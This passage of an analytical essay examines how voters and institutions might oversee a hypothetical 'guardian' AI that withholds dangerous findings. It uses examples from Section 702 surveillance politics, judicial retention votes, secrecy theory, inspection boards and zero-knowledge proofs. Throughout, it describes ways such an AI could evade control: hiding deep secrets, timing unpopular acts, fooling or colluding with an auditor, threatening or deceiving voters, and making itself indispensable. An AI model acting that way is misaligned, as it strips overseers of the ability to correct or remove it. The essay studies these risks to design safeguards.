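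The Senate did not take up that bill before the deadline. Wyden offered a three-week extension if the government released the ruling, and Cotton refused. Later that day Congress agreed to a 45-day extension. According to The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA's Biggest Backers* (2026), Wyden consented in return for a letter from Cotton and Mark Warner, the committee's top Democrat, asking the administration to declassify the ruling within 15 days. The administration did not do so.

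The main recorded votes were:

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | House | Five years, with changes | 200 | 220 |
| 29 April | House | Three years, with changes | 235 | 191 |
| 5 June | Senate | Motion to take up a renewal | 47 | 52 |
| 11 June | House | Three weeks, no changes | 198 | 218 |

House leaders used a fast procedure for the last vote that required a two-thirds majority, but the bill did not win even a simple majority. The power lapsed at the end of the next day.

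### Objections to the power and to the people

The power ended because members had two different complaints. Some objected to what the law allowed, above all warrantless searches for Americans. Others had been willing to renew it until they saw who would be in charge.

The first complaint was enough to defeat the renewals in mid-April, and it also explains most of the Republican opposition in June. Seven Republican senators voted no on 5 June, and a key objection among them was the lack of a warrant requirement, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Even if all seven had voted yes, the motion would have had only 54 votes, short of the 60 that such motions usually need.

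The second complaint arose in early June, when Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the federal housing finance agency and was known for attacking the president's perceived enemies. A three-year deal had seemed to be progressing, but Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew while Pulte was the choice, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

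Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, is the clearest case. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes him on the issue, quoted him as saying that Trump had never abused the power and that he "would know it pretty much in real time if he did". In the debate of 10 June, he said that negotiators had been close to a great deal until the Pulte appointment, according to the Congressional Record (2026). He suggested that the president let the official next in line take over. Nancy Pelosi said that Pulte plus Kash Patel, the FBI director, "equals 'no'". Earlier in the debate, Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, argued that the director of national intelligence has no authority to run the searches and complained that members were debating personalities instead of policy.

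The vote totals fit this account. On 29 April, 42 Democrats voted for renewal and 22 Republicans voted against. On 11 June, 7 Democrats voted for and 19 Republicans against, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 11, 2026* (2026). Republican opposition had barely changed, while Democratic support had fallen by 35. If 35 more Democrats had voted for the June bill instead of against it, the count would have been 233 to 183, a majority but less than two thirds. The comparison is rough because the April bill contained changes and the June bill did not, and some Democrats were tired of short extensions.

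Any effect of the secret ruling on the vote totals is harder to find. Jamie Raskin, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, cited it on 10 June, arguing that the FBI had evaded the 2024 rules and did not know how many searches for Americans it had made the year before. But he spent much of the speech on Pulte. The ruling gave opponents a reason to demand delay and gave Wyden something to bargain for. Pulte's appointment, which was public and easy to understand, probably lost the bill many more votes.

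### After the lapse

Collection continued after 12 June. The law kept existing court orders in force until they expired, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, and the March order runs for a year. Raskin had argued in the debate that this made a no vote safe. Some members feared that companies would stop cooperating, and Himes told reporters that nobody had tested the arrangement in court, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The agencies have not yet had to work without the power, so the lapse can't show how dangerous ending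 it would be.

Trump had nominated Clayton within hours of the House vote, and the Senate confirmed him on 28 July. His confirmation removed the objection to Pulte but did not restore the power. The Intercept (2026) reported in June that Democrats were already divided. Wyden still wanted a warrant requirement, while Warner regretted losing the easiest route to renewal. Trump said he would oppose renewal unless Congress attached his elections bill. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that by mid-July members seemed in no hurry to renew the power.

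The government missed the 13 September legal deadline to declassify the ruling or at least publish a summary of its legal conclusions. On 26 October Wyden and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, demanded the release and asked for the names of the officials responsible. They argued that if the administration would not follow such a simple instruction, it was unclear why anyone should trust it to follow the other legal limits on the power, according to Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*.

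This is a good argument, and it would also apply to a guardian. A clever guardian would be careful never to miss a public deadline, so a spotless public record is weak evidence of honesty in secret matters. A broken public promise would be much stronger evidence of dishonesty.

Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections on 3 November, while the ruling was still secret. Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director then asked Congress to renew the power before the new members arrived in January. Himes, who had voted no in June, told Republicans to "get this thing done", according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). His change of position is further evidence that he had objected to the official rather than the power.

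*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters hoped to put the renewal in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. More than two dozen groups protested on 12 November that this would prevent an open debate and vote on reforms, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. The matter was unresolved on 18 November, and the ruling was still unpublished in early December. The March order will probably expire on 17 March 2027.

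### Judges whom voters barely know

In a retention election, voters decide whether a judge, who runs unopposed, should stay in office for another term. If the judge loses, someone else fills the vacancy, often appointed by the governor from a list of nominees. A retention election is closer to the guardian's renewal than a normal election is, because people vote on a single incumbent without knowing exactly who or what would come next.

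Judges almost always win retention elections. Larry Aspin, a political scientist, counted 6,306 of these elections in ten states for *Judicial Retention Election Trends 1964–2006* (2007), and judges lost only 56, a retention rate of 99.1 per cent. A guardian that faced a vote every twenty years and won at the same rate would have about a 91 per cent chance of surviving ten votes in a row, which would keep it in place for two centuries.

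The rate at which voters retain judges can't show that they would notice a bad one, because it would be very similar if they said yes to nearly everyone. It also doesn't prove that voters approve judges without thinking. Most judges may deserve to stay, and some weak ones may retire before they face a vote.

The few judges who lose retention votes usually do so after a public controversy. In 2009 the Iowa Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the state had to allow same-sex marriage. Three of its seven justices were on the ballot in November 2010, and opponents of the ruling campaigned to remove them, with a lot of money from outside the state. The justices did not raise money or campaign. All three lost, with about 45 per cent of the vote each. No Iowa justice had lost since the state adopted retention elections in 1962. Lower-court judges on the same ballot kept their seats.

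The ruling stood after the removals, and the anger behind them faded. A fourth justice who had joined the ruling kept his seat in 2012, and the other three, including its author, won comfortably in 2016. The justices had all made the same decision, so whether they kept their seats depended a good deal on when they faced the voters. A guardian that could choose when to do something unpopular would presumably do it soon after a renewal, so that people had almost 20 years to get used to it before the next vote.

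An expensive campaign against a judge doesn't always succeed. In November 2025 three Pennsylvania justices, all elected as Democrats, faced a retention vote that could have ended their party's majority on the court. Republicans campaigned against them, Democrats and their allies campaigned for them, and the two sides spent millions of dollars. All three won ten more years (subject to the retirement age of 75) with a little over 60 per cent of the vote. The only Pennsylvania justice ever to lose a retention election was Russell Nigro in 2005. Voters were furious that year because the legislature had raised its own pay, along with judges' pay, in the middle of the night. The legislators who passed the raise weren't on the ballot, but Nigro was.

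### What moves voters who know little

Nigro's defeat fits the finding in Aspin and William Hall's *Political Trust and Judicial Retention Elections* (1987) that judges' average share of the vote tended to rise and fall with Americans' general trust in government. Voters who know nothing about a particular judge can end up voting on their feelings about officials in general. A guardian might similarly win easily in a prosperous decade and struggle in a bad one, regardless of how it had handled the knowledge it withheld.

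Voters also use party as a substitute for knowledge. In a survey of Californians for *The Effect of Partisan Information on Voters in Nonpartisan Elections* (1988), Peverill Squire and Eric Smith told some people which governor had appointed each justice. Those people were more likely to have an opinion about keeping the justice, and their opinions divided more along party lines, although the information revealed little about how well the justice did the job. If one political movement had founded the guardian, many people might vote on it for the rest of their lives according to what they thought of that movement.

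A higher threshold also makes refusal more common, though it doesn't by itself make voters better informed. Illinois requires 60 per cent of the vote to retain a judge, not a simple majority. In 2020 Thomas Kilbride became the first Illinois Supreme Court justice to lose a retention vote, even though more than 56 per cent of voters voted to keep him.

### How far a guardian is like them

Section 702 shows that people can refuse to renew a security power even when much of the evidence is secret and officials warn of disaster. The sunset clause made refusal much easier. The House voted for a three-year renewal in April by a majority of 44, but the power still lapsed six weeks later because no bill passed both chambers. If the power had been permanent, opponents would have needed to pass a repeal, and there is no sign that they had the votes. A guardian's mandate that ended by default would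 give its opponents the same advantage, although renewal would need only one worldwide vote instead of the approval of two chambers and a president.

Refusing also carried little risk, because members knew that collection would probably continue for nine months and that they could restore the power whenever they agreed on terms. Voters who remove a judge risk little too, since another judge will do the work. Ending a guardian's mandate might expose everyone to 140 dangerous discoveries, and people might not be able to reverse the decision in time. I expect voters would be even more reluctant to end the mandate than to remove a judge.

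Distrust would also work differently. Democrats who distrusted Pulte could ask for someone else and still keep the power in place, and the president did nominate someone else. The guardian has no director to replace, so anyone who distrusts it has to vote against the whole mandate, including the protection they may still want.

Almost everything the public learned about the March ruling came from people independent of the agencies. Judges examined the filters and objected, someone described the ruling to reporters, and Wyden kept mentioning it on the Senate floor, where the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say. If nobody outside the agencies had known about the filters, the public would have had only the fact sheets and their figure of 98.9 per cent. If a guardian AI is the only one that knows its secrets, no judge, leaker or senator can contradict it.

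Even with all those people involved, the government missed its deadline for releasing the ruling and faced no consequences, since the law set no automatic penalty. The law also allowed 180 days for the release, which put the deadline three months after the lapse and well after the votes the ruling might have informed. A founding law for a guardian AI could avoid both mistakes by requiring each report some months before the vote and ending the mandate if the report did not appear.

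In both records, voters and legislators mostly punished what they could see, such as a marriage ruling, a pay rise or an alarming appointment. A guardian that closed a popular laboratory for good reasons might therefore be more likely to lose a renewal vote than one that secretly suppressed a safer successor.

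## Public rules and inspectors for secret knowledge

The guardian would lose votes for suppressing a safer successor only if somebody found out. Democracies deal with conduct the public can't see by passing public laws about what officials may hide and appointing people to examine the hidden material on everyone's behalf. Nobody has yet tried either method on a secret-keeper much cleverer than the people checking it.

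### Publishing the rule and hiding the details

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson describes a dilemma. Some policies that citizens might want would fail if everyone knew about them, but citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they know nothing about. His answer is second-order publicity, which means officials may keep secrets if a publicly made decision allows it. For example, a town could vote for surprise restaurant inspections. Everyone would know the rule, only the inspectors would know the dates, and anyone could look up the results afterwards.

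Thompson and Amy Gutmann had earlier worked out conditions for this. Officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding details. Citizens must be able to decide on the policy in advance and review the details later. In an example from Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), a government that wanted secret prisons would first need citizens' approval to have them, though it could keep any particular prison secret.

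The twenty-year guardian meets most of these conditions, since people know about the secrecy and vote on whether it continues. It does not fully meet the condition of later review, because some findings may never be safe to publish.

Thompson's idea resembles a test that Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim (the principle behind it) "is incompatible with publicity". In one of his examples, a large state has a policy of annexing any small neighbour whose territory divides its own. If it announced this policy, the small states would unite against it, which Kant took as a sign that the policy is unjust. Passing the test doesn't prove that a policy is right. The test applies to the principle rather than to each act, so it allows some secrecy.

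The guardian could announce that it withholds any finding that would let a small group kill a million people, and go on doing so. If it announced that it withholds whatever might cost it the next vote, people would vote it out. These are sensible results, but they depend on how generally one states the principle. Police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, but they can announce that they sometimes raid without warning. Similarly, the guardian could describe either principle as "withholding what would endanger the mission" and publish that without trouble.

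Power also distorts the test. Kant thought a ruler with irresistible power could openly threaten rebels with death, because publicity would not defeat his purpose. The encyclopedia points out that, by this reasoning, the stronger a despot is, the more of his principles pass. A guardian that nobody could remove would pass with almost any principle, so the test is useful only if the renewal vote can really end the guardian's power.

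The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view to Kant. He thought that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong action right, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. A guardian that cared only about preventing deaths might reason the same way and leave a few findings off its published list because it expected voters to react badly to learning of them.

### Shallow and deep secrets

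The 140 findings on the list are shallow secrets, because people know that the guardian is withholding them. A finding left off the list would be a deep secret. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) takes this distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele and makes it a matter of degree. The depth of a government secret depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people know, how much they know and when they find out.

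By these measures, the guardian's list is mixed. Everyone knows before voting that the findings exist, but they know only the number and the field. Only the guardian knows the contents, so nobody with a different job or loyalties can object from the inside. Pozen thinks it is very important for the people who know a secret to be diverse, though there don't have to be many of them. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers might stop it, because their main job is to enforce the law and the plot breaks it.

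Pozen thinks people can democratically agree to shallow secrecy, because they can decide in advance how much openness to give up and judge the results afterward. He doubts they can meaningfully agree to deep secrecy, because they could not learn about, check or influence what followed. He compares agreeing to deep secrecy to voting to give up the right to vote.

A founding law should at least require the guardian to count every finding it withholds, including those whose category would reveal the danger if named. The list could read "90 in biology, 30 in chemistry, 20 in computing, 6 undisclosed", and voters would know that the 6 existed. American agencies are more secretive when they refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even a rule allowing such replies could pass Kant's test if the public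 has discussed the permitted grounds and there are checks on the procedure.

Pozen also recommends making officials report how they interpret their legal powers. This rule would suit the guardian well. For example, publishing whether it counts a danger to itself as "a danger to civilisation" would not help anyone make a plague. Pozen admits that reporting rules are limited because nobody can list in advance everything that will matter to voters. Laws that let citizens request documents don't fill this gap, since people have to know roughly what to ask for.

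### Who decides what is too dangerous

All these rules leave someone to judge how much harm publication would do. Sagar argues that this is a structural flaw, because the public can't weigh the harm of disclosing something without seeing it. It has to leave the judgement to the officials it wants to check, which he says is "like asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Officials can also refuse to give their reasons by claiming that disclosing them would do harm. For half a century, he reports, US intelligence agencies fought off attempts to learn even their total budget. A former CIA director told Congress that releasing a single figure would start a debate about what it included, which would soon reveal the details of the agencies' activities.

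Sagar also points out that the number of secrets can't show whether they are necessary. If the guardian's list grew from 140 findings to 400, the guardian might have become more secretive, or science might have become more dangerous. It would also be inconsistent for people to ignore a claim just because the evidence for it is secret, since they authorised the secrecy in the belief that some things had to stay hidden.

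The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, is more hopeful. On a common view of political authority, a legitimate government's decision binds people because of who made it, even if they think it mistaken. She argues that if a decision can bind citizens who disagree with it, it can also bind citizens who don't know its details, as long as they know and authorise the rules under which officials make it. This holds only if officials stay within limits that citizens have set, and citizens have some means of controlling them and holding them to account. She defends only shallow secrets, because a restriction that is itself secret can't guide anyone's behaviour and so can't have authority over them.

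If Mokrosinska is right, the guardian could be entitled to withhold the 140 findings without telling anyone what they are. The founding law could set limits on this secrecy, but there is little control over whether the guardian keeps to them. In place of general publicity, Mokrosinska suggests publishing secrets once they are no longer dangerous and letting committees see them in the meantime. The guardian offers to publish some of the findings once they are safe, but it has no committee.

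Mokrosinska (2022) argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that necessity alone gives a democratic state no authority to keep secrets. Her argument would also count against a guardian that called such conditions a luxury when civilisation is at stake. She explains in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that if a large enough threat allows officials to break a rule, they can always argue that a new, unforeseen threat calls for a lower threshold. A guardian allowed to withhold only knowledge that could kill a million people will eventually find some that could kill 900,000, and will have a good argument for an exception.

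She does allow that a community may look back on an unauthorised act and have no reason to regret it. The act is then "vindicated", though still unjustified. This could excuse a guardian that exceeded its powers to stop a plague, but people would have to learn enough about the plague to judge whether they had reason to regret what the guardian did.

### Inspectors and elected delegates

The obvious remedy is to let a few people see the files. Suppose the founders create a 12-member board of sworn scientists and elected delegates. Before each renewal, the board opens 20 of the 140 files at random and checks whether each finding is as dangerous as the guardian claims. If the guardian has misdescribed 14 of the 140, the board has about a 90 per cent chance of opening at least one of those. Voters would learn the result without the board having to see more than 20 of the secrets.

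Random selection stops the guardian from choosing which of the listed files the board sees, but a deep secret isn't on the list, so it can't be drawn. Overseers of intelligence agencies have the same problem. Sagar reports that most members of the US Senate Intelligence Committee learned about President Bush's warrantless wiretapping from the news.

Sagar's deeper objection is that a committee shifts the danger of abuse to its own members. They can't each be free to publish what they see, so they have to decide as a group, probably by majority. If most members wanted the guardian to stay, they could withhold an embarrassing file. If most were hostile to it, they could make a reasonable decision look sinister. Either way, voters couldn't see the evidence and would have no good reason to trust the committee.

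Some of this depends on how the board is designed. Mokrosinska recommends including members of the opposition, citing Germany, where the majority and minority parties take turns chairing the committee that oversees intelligence. She also discusses letting a small group vote to pass what it has seen to a different group, so that its members never know whether their work will stay private. The guardian's founders could also let each inspector object publicly without giving reasons. Voters would then know whether the board had split 12 to 0 or 7 to 5. They would be in much the same position as Americans who heard senators disagree about the secret surveillance ruling, but that is better than hearing only from the guardian.

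Deference is harder to prevent. According to Sagar, American courts have the legal power to review for themselves whether a document should stay classified, but they have upheld the government in nearly every case, reasoning that judges lack the full picture that intelligence chiefs have. An inspector who disagreed with a superintelligence about virology would have far more reason than those judges to doubt herself.

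Inspectors also create a new danger, since anyone who understands a recipe for a plague can sell it or reveal it under torture. Sagar concludes that democracies mostly discover abuses of secrecy through leaks. An inspector with enough freedom to expose the guardian's misconduct could also publish the recipe. A sensible law would give inspectors much wider access to files about the guardian's own conduct than to files about pathogens, because the conduct files are often less dangerous.

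### A panel chosen by lot

Inspectors may begin to identify with the guardian after working beside it for years. A panel of ordinary people, chosen at random to serve for a few weeks, would have less time to do so, and nobody could bribe its members before the draw. They would see a selection of files and then vote on renewal. The rest of the public would learn how people like them voted after seeing the files.

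A larger panel represents the public better but keeps secrets worse. Suppose 60 per cent of people would vote to renew if they had seen the files, and each panel member has a 1 per cent chance of ever revealing something dangerous:

| Panel size | Chance that its majority matches the informed public | Chance that at least one member reveals something dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 77% | 12% |
| 101 | 98% | 64% |

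If each of ten renewals had a new panel of 13, 130 people would have seen some of the files, and there would be a 73 per cent chance that at least one of them revealed something dangerous. The founders could keep panel members under surveillance for life, but then few people would want to serve.

The panel would also need somebody to explain the science. If the guardian did it, the panel's verdict would depend partly on how persuasive the guardian was, since it would be speaking to 13 people in a closed room with nobody able to challenge it. Independent scientists would be better teachers, but they would have to learn the secrets too. A panel might be more useful for judging material that needs little explanation. Its members could read the guardian's reasons for closing laboratories and say whether they found them acceptable.

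### Special advocates and the duty to give the gist

In some terrorism and immigration cases, British courts hear secret evidence in a closed session that the person affected and his own lawyers can't attend. He is given an outline of the evidence, and a special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, attends on his behalf. She can challenge the evidence and argue that he should see more of it. But once she has read the secret evidence, she generally can't discuss the case with him without permission. If it places him at a meeting in Leeds, she may have no way of finding out that he was in hospital that day.

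In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), nine Law Lords considered how much the government must tell such a person. The case concerned control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews on terrorism suspects without a criminal trial. Following a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, the Law Lords held that a suspect must know enough about the allegations, often called the gist, to give his special advocate effective instructions. The government could keep its sources and much of the detail secret. But the hearing was unfair if the government gave him only general assertions and its case depended solely or decisively on secret evidence, however strong that evidence was.

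After the ruling, the government had to either disclose the gist or revoke the order, and in AF's case it revoked the order. Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result only because he felt bound by the European judgment, which he thought was wrong and might destroy the system of control orders. The duty to disclose the gist doesn't apply to every closed hearing. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance was not automatically entitled to the gist in his discrimination claim.

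A version of this would help people the guardian restricts. If it closed a laboratory that studies bat viruses, a special advocate would read the file and argue the laboratory's case, and the director would receive the gist of it. If courts overturned 9 of 60 such closures in a term, voters would have some evidence about whether the guardian had kept to its mandate.

But even the gist may be dangerous. A director who is told "You were one step away from a withheld finding" would know to look at the next step. If the guardian refused to give the gist, the British rule would let the laboratory reopen, and it might make the discovery anyway. Britain could tolerate ending a control order because one suspect was unlikely to destroy the country. A guardian would probably demand an exception for its most dangerous cases, which are also the cases where an outsider would most want to test its judgement.

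### Release once a defence exists

Publishing findings after they become harmless avoids most of these problems, because nobody new learns a secret while it is dangerous. Deciding when to publish is difficult. Governments often use fixed dates or regular reviews. Mokrosinska mentions Dutch rules that open secret files after 25, 50 or 75 years, and a Polish requirement to review them every five years. A fixed date works for meeting minutes, but instructions for easily making nuclear weapons would be just as dangerous after 75 years.

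Jeremy Bentham, an early defender of publicity, believed that publishing any state secret eventually stops being harmful. Yet he admitted that there seemed to be hardly any limit on how long secrecy might be needed in defence and foreign relations. Somebody therefore has to decide when a secret is safe to publish, and Sagar notes that an abusive government can say that publication is still unsafe. Bentham hoped that new officeholders would expose their predecessors. Sagar replies that they may have their own reasons for hiding things, and he cites an order by President George W. Bush that let a sitting president withhold the papers of past ones. As long as the guardian kept being renewed, it would have no successor who could expose it.

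The founders could tie release to events that anyone can observe. For example, the guardian might have to publish a finding within a year of the relevant vaccine reaching 90 per cent of the world's population. But it would have to name the vaccine in advance, which would reveal the type of virus, and it might be able to use its control over research to delay the vaccine. Under a stronger rule, the guardian would have to release each finding on a set date unless the inspectors confirmed that it was still dangerous. The guardian would then need to convince the inspectors every time it wanted to keep a secret longer, though this brings back all the problems of having inspectors.

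Even under a perfect publication schedule, voters learn about the guardian's conduct years late. A finding published in year 45 shows whether the guardian was honest in year 15, but by then people have voted twice more. Sagar borrows Tocqueville's remark that democracies learn from their mistakes, but often too late.

### A second AI as auditor

Another AI might understand the files and be harder to outwit than a human inspector. It could read all 140, compare them with the guardian's mandate and report to the public. The founders could also restrict it in ways they could never restrict a person, by running it on an isolated computer, allowing it to answer only ten yes-or-no questions fixed in advance, and erasing it afterwards. Ten such answers can form only 1,024 different messages, far too few to spell out a pathogen's genome.

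Voters would then have to decide whether to believe the auditor. If the same company had built both systems in similar ways, they might share blind spots, and the auditor would miss the errors those caused. Having separate teams build the two systems with different methods could reduce the overlap. People could also test the auditor by planting files with known mistakes among the real ones. If it found 48 of 50, they could be fairly confident of its competence, but they still wouldn't know whether it would report honestly on the real files, especially if it could tell which files were planted.

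The auditor might also side with the guardian. Both could conclude, without communicating, that a damaging report would lead to a catastrophe. An auditor much weaker than the guardian would be easier for people to understand and control, but the guardian could probably fool it with a well-made false file.

Arms-control researchers have worked on a simpler form of the same idea. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) describe "information barriers", automated systems that measure a warhead and display only whether it is valid. The warhead's owner might tamper with the electronics to fake a pass, and the inspector might tamper with them to steal the design. Engineers have struggled to build a system that both sides trust, even though it only has to produce a yes-or-no result. In *A New Approach to Nuclear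 Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston add that the barriers make inspection systems much more complex and harder to certify.

### Proving a claim without revealing the secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets you convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to him, have different colours. He holds them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You can always tell whether he swapped them if the colours differ, but you could only guess if they were the same. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers he is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

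*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) applied this idea to disarmament. An inspector wants to know whether the object a host country presents is a real warhead, and the host doesn't want her to learn how its warheads work. The protocol compares the object with a reference warhead that she already believes is real, perhaps because she picked it herself from a missile in active service.

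A beam of neutrons passes through the object and hits detectors behind it. Each detector contains droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Dense parts of the object block more neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly exposes the detectors to a "negative" of the picture beforehand.

Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,200 bubbles per detector. At one spot the real warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 700 bubbles, so the host preloads that detector with 500. At a denser spot only 400 would form, so he preloads 800. If the inspected object matches, every detector ends up with about 1,200, just as if nothing had stood in the beam. The inspector could have predicted this before she arrived, so she learns nothing about the design from the counts. If a fake produces 850 bubbles at the first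 spot, that detector will show 1,350. Random noise is only about 35 bubbles either way, so she will notice the extra 150.

The host could try to cheat by preparing a negative that fits the fake. To prevent this, he has to prepare a set of detectors for each object, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. With one real warhead and one fake, a cheating host has an even chance of getting the match he needs. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a mismatch leaves part of the hidden picture visible.

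Philippe and colleagues tested the method in 2016 with harmless objects. They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in a pattern to stand in for a warhead and hid them under an aluminium hood. Seven detectors recorded a beam of high-energy neutrons. The researchers tested one object identical to the reference and four with altered patterns, repeating each measurement ten times to reach a total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. They could confirm that an object matched without revealing its shape or composition, and could tell when one differed significantly.

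This proof of principle used one viewing angle and one neutron energy, and a real inspection would need more of both. Philippe and colleagues also calculated that in a larger inspection, with ten objects and a test that wrongly passes a mismatch one time in ten, a cheating host would escape detection in at most 19 per cent of rounds. After three independent rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection would be below 1 per cent.

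### What the guardian could prove this way

The guardian's secrets are mostly information, so it would need a mathematical version of the method. In the 1980s cryptographers showed that, under standard assumptions, mathematical proofs of this kind exist for any claim whose evidence a computer could check quickly. Nearly every other check gets weaker as the guardian gets smarter, but some of these proofs stay reliable however smart it is, as long as it can't predict or influence the checker's random choices.

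Imagine a public computer model that estimates how easily a virus would spread through the air. The guardian could prove that it holds a genetic sequence which the model rates as extremely contagious, and nobody would see the sequence. That would be much better than its bare word, but it has three weaknesses:

- The proof concerns the model's rating. A superintelligence might be able to design a harmless sequence that the model overrates.
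- Announcing the result tells attackers that such a sequence exists, and the public model gives them a way to search for it.
- A high rating doesn't show that the danger is current, because the guardian might already have a cheap cure.

The comparison with warheads also fails because a treaty inspector has a trusted reference to check a warhead against, while no such reference exists for a danger that only the guardian has seen. Someone has to decide what counts as a dangerous file before any proof can show that a particular file qualifies.

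The guardian could still prove that the withheld files complied with any rules in its mandate that were precise enough for a computer to check.

### What inspection can certify

Every method of checking secrets while they are still dangerous is limited. Inspectors, panel members, advocates and AI auditors can use their judgement on the files, but they become additional holders of the knowledge, and voters have to trust them. A zero-knowledge proof creates no new holder, but it can establish only a claim stated exactly in advance. For example, it can show that a file matches a description, but not that the danger justifies the guardian's rule. That depends on how soon someone else would make the discovery, what other protection would cost and how much freedom people would give up for safety.

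The devices also differ in how far they help with the three things a voter has to judge:

| Device | Who else learns the secrets | Is the danger still real? | Has the guardian kept to its mandate? | Would an alternative do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and delegates | A small board | For the files they open | Partly, but not for files left off the list | Only if the board can judge rival plans |
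| Citizens' panel | 13 or more members of the public | Only as well as someone explains it | Partly | Shows what informed people would prefer |
| Special advocates | One lawyer per case | Rarely | Case by case | No |
| Release once a defence exists | Nobody until it is safe | No, only whether it was real | Yes, but years late | Only if the alternative becomes safe to publish |
| AI auditor | Another AI | Yes, if voters can trust it | Yes, if voters can trust it | Perhaps, if voters can trust it |
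| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | Only that a file passes a fixed test | Only for very precise rules | No |

Alternatives are the hardest to judge. An inspector could say whether any of the 90 biological findings would defeat the plan to monitor DNA manufacturers instead, and a yes or no would reveal much less than the findings themselves. But she would have to understand all 90, since a random sample of 20 could easily miss one that defeats the plan. Giving voters more useful answers therefore requires her to learn more dangerous knowledge.

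A combination could still improve on the published list. A small board with opposing members could check random files, give yes-or-no answers about rival plans and record its dissents in public. Laboratories could have special advocates, and findings could become public by default once a defence existed. The guardian would then no longer be the only holder of the withheld knowledge, which its founders might not have planned at first. They would have to set this system up before handing over power, because afterwards the guardian could object that giving anyone else access to the files was too dangerous, and nobody outside could check whether it was right.

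## Whether a vote against renewal could still take effect

Political writers used to argue that people who stay in a country have silently agreed to obey its government. David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied with the case of a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by leaping into the ocean and drowning. Hume thought nobody could seriously say that the man freely consents to the captain's rule by staying on board. He thought a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on each day's wages is hardly freer to leave his country.

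Hume also held that silence can count as consent only if people believe the matter depends on their choice. A renewal vote meets this test much better, because people are asked directly and promised that their answer will be acted on. But the guardian might stay after losing, or the world might not survive without it. In either case, the voters would be in much the same position as the man on the ship.

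### Warnings and threats

Suppose the guardian tells voters that millions of people will die if they vote no. On an account that draws heavily on the philosopher Robert Nozick, this is a threat if the guardian proposes to make them worse off for refusing, and a warning if it describes harm that would come from elsewhere. A sailor who says he will shoot a man for jumping into the water is threatening him, while one who tells him the water is freezing is helping him. Voters who hear a true warning can still consent, just as a patient can consent to an unpleasant drug he needs to stay alive.

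American courts have had to tell warnings from threats in another kind of vote, the union election, where an employer may want to tell employees that a union would ruin the company. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), the Supreme Court allowed such a prediction if it was based on objective fact and concerned demonstrably probable consequences beyond the employer's control, according to the summary in U.S. Reports. In *NLRB v. C. J. Pearson Co.* (1969), the First Circuit applied this rule to a letter that an employer had phrased as questions. The court explained that predicting disaster without objective evidence is improper even if the employer would do nothing to cause it.

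By this standard, the guardian could not properly warn voters about a withheld finding unless someone else had checked the evidence. It would also control some of the consequences of its removal, since the number of deaths would depend partly on how well it had helped people prepare.

Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that a believable bluff is likely to be more wrong than a deliberately false warning about harm from another source, and wrong in a different way. So a guardian that exaggerated the danger from terrorists would probably be doing less wrong than one that falsely threatened to release a plague itself. But the exaggeration would still deceive the voters, which is enough to invalidate their consent.

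A warning can also be true because of what the speaker did earlier. Suppose 200 laboratories could develop vaccines quickly at the founding, and the guardian closed 150 of them as too dangerous. At year 40 it warns that people could not cope with a new virus on their own. The warning accurately describes the world of year 40, but the guardian has made refusing renewal much more dangerous than it would have been at the founding. The founding seems the fairer baseline, because the vote was meant to let people take their power back. Even if the guardian had good reasons for every closure, voters would have fewer options than the founders intended.

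### How refusal gets harder

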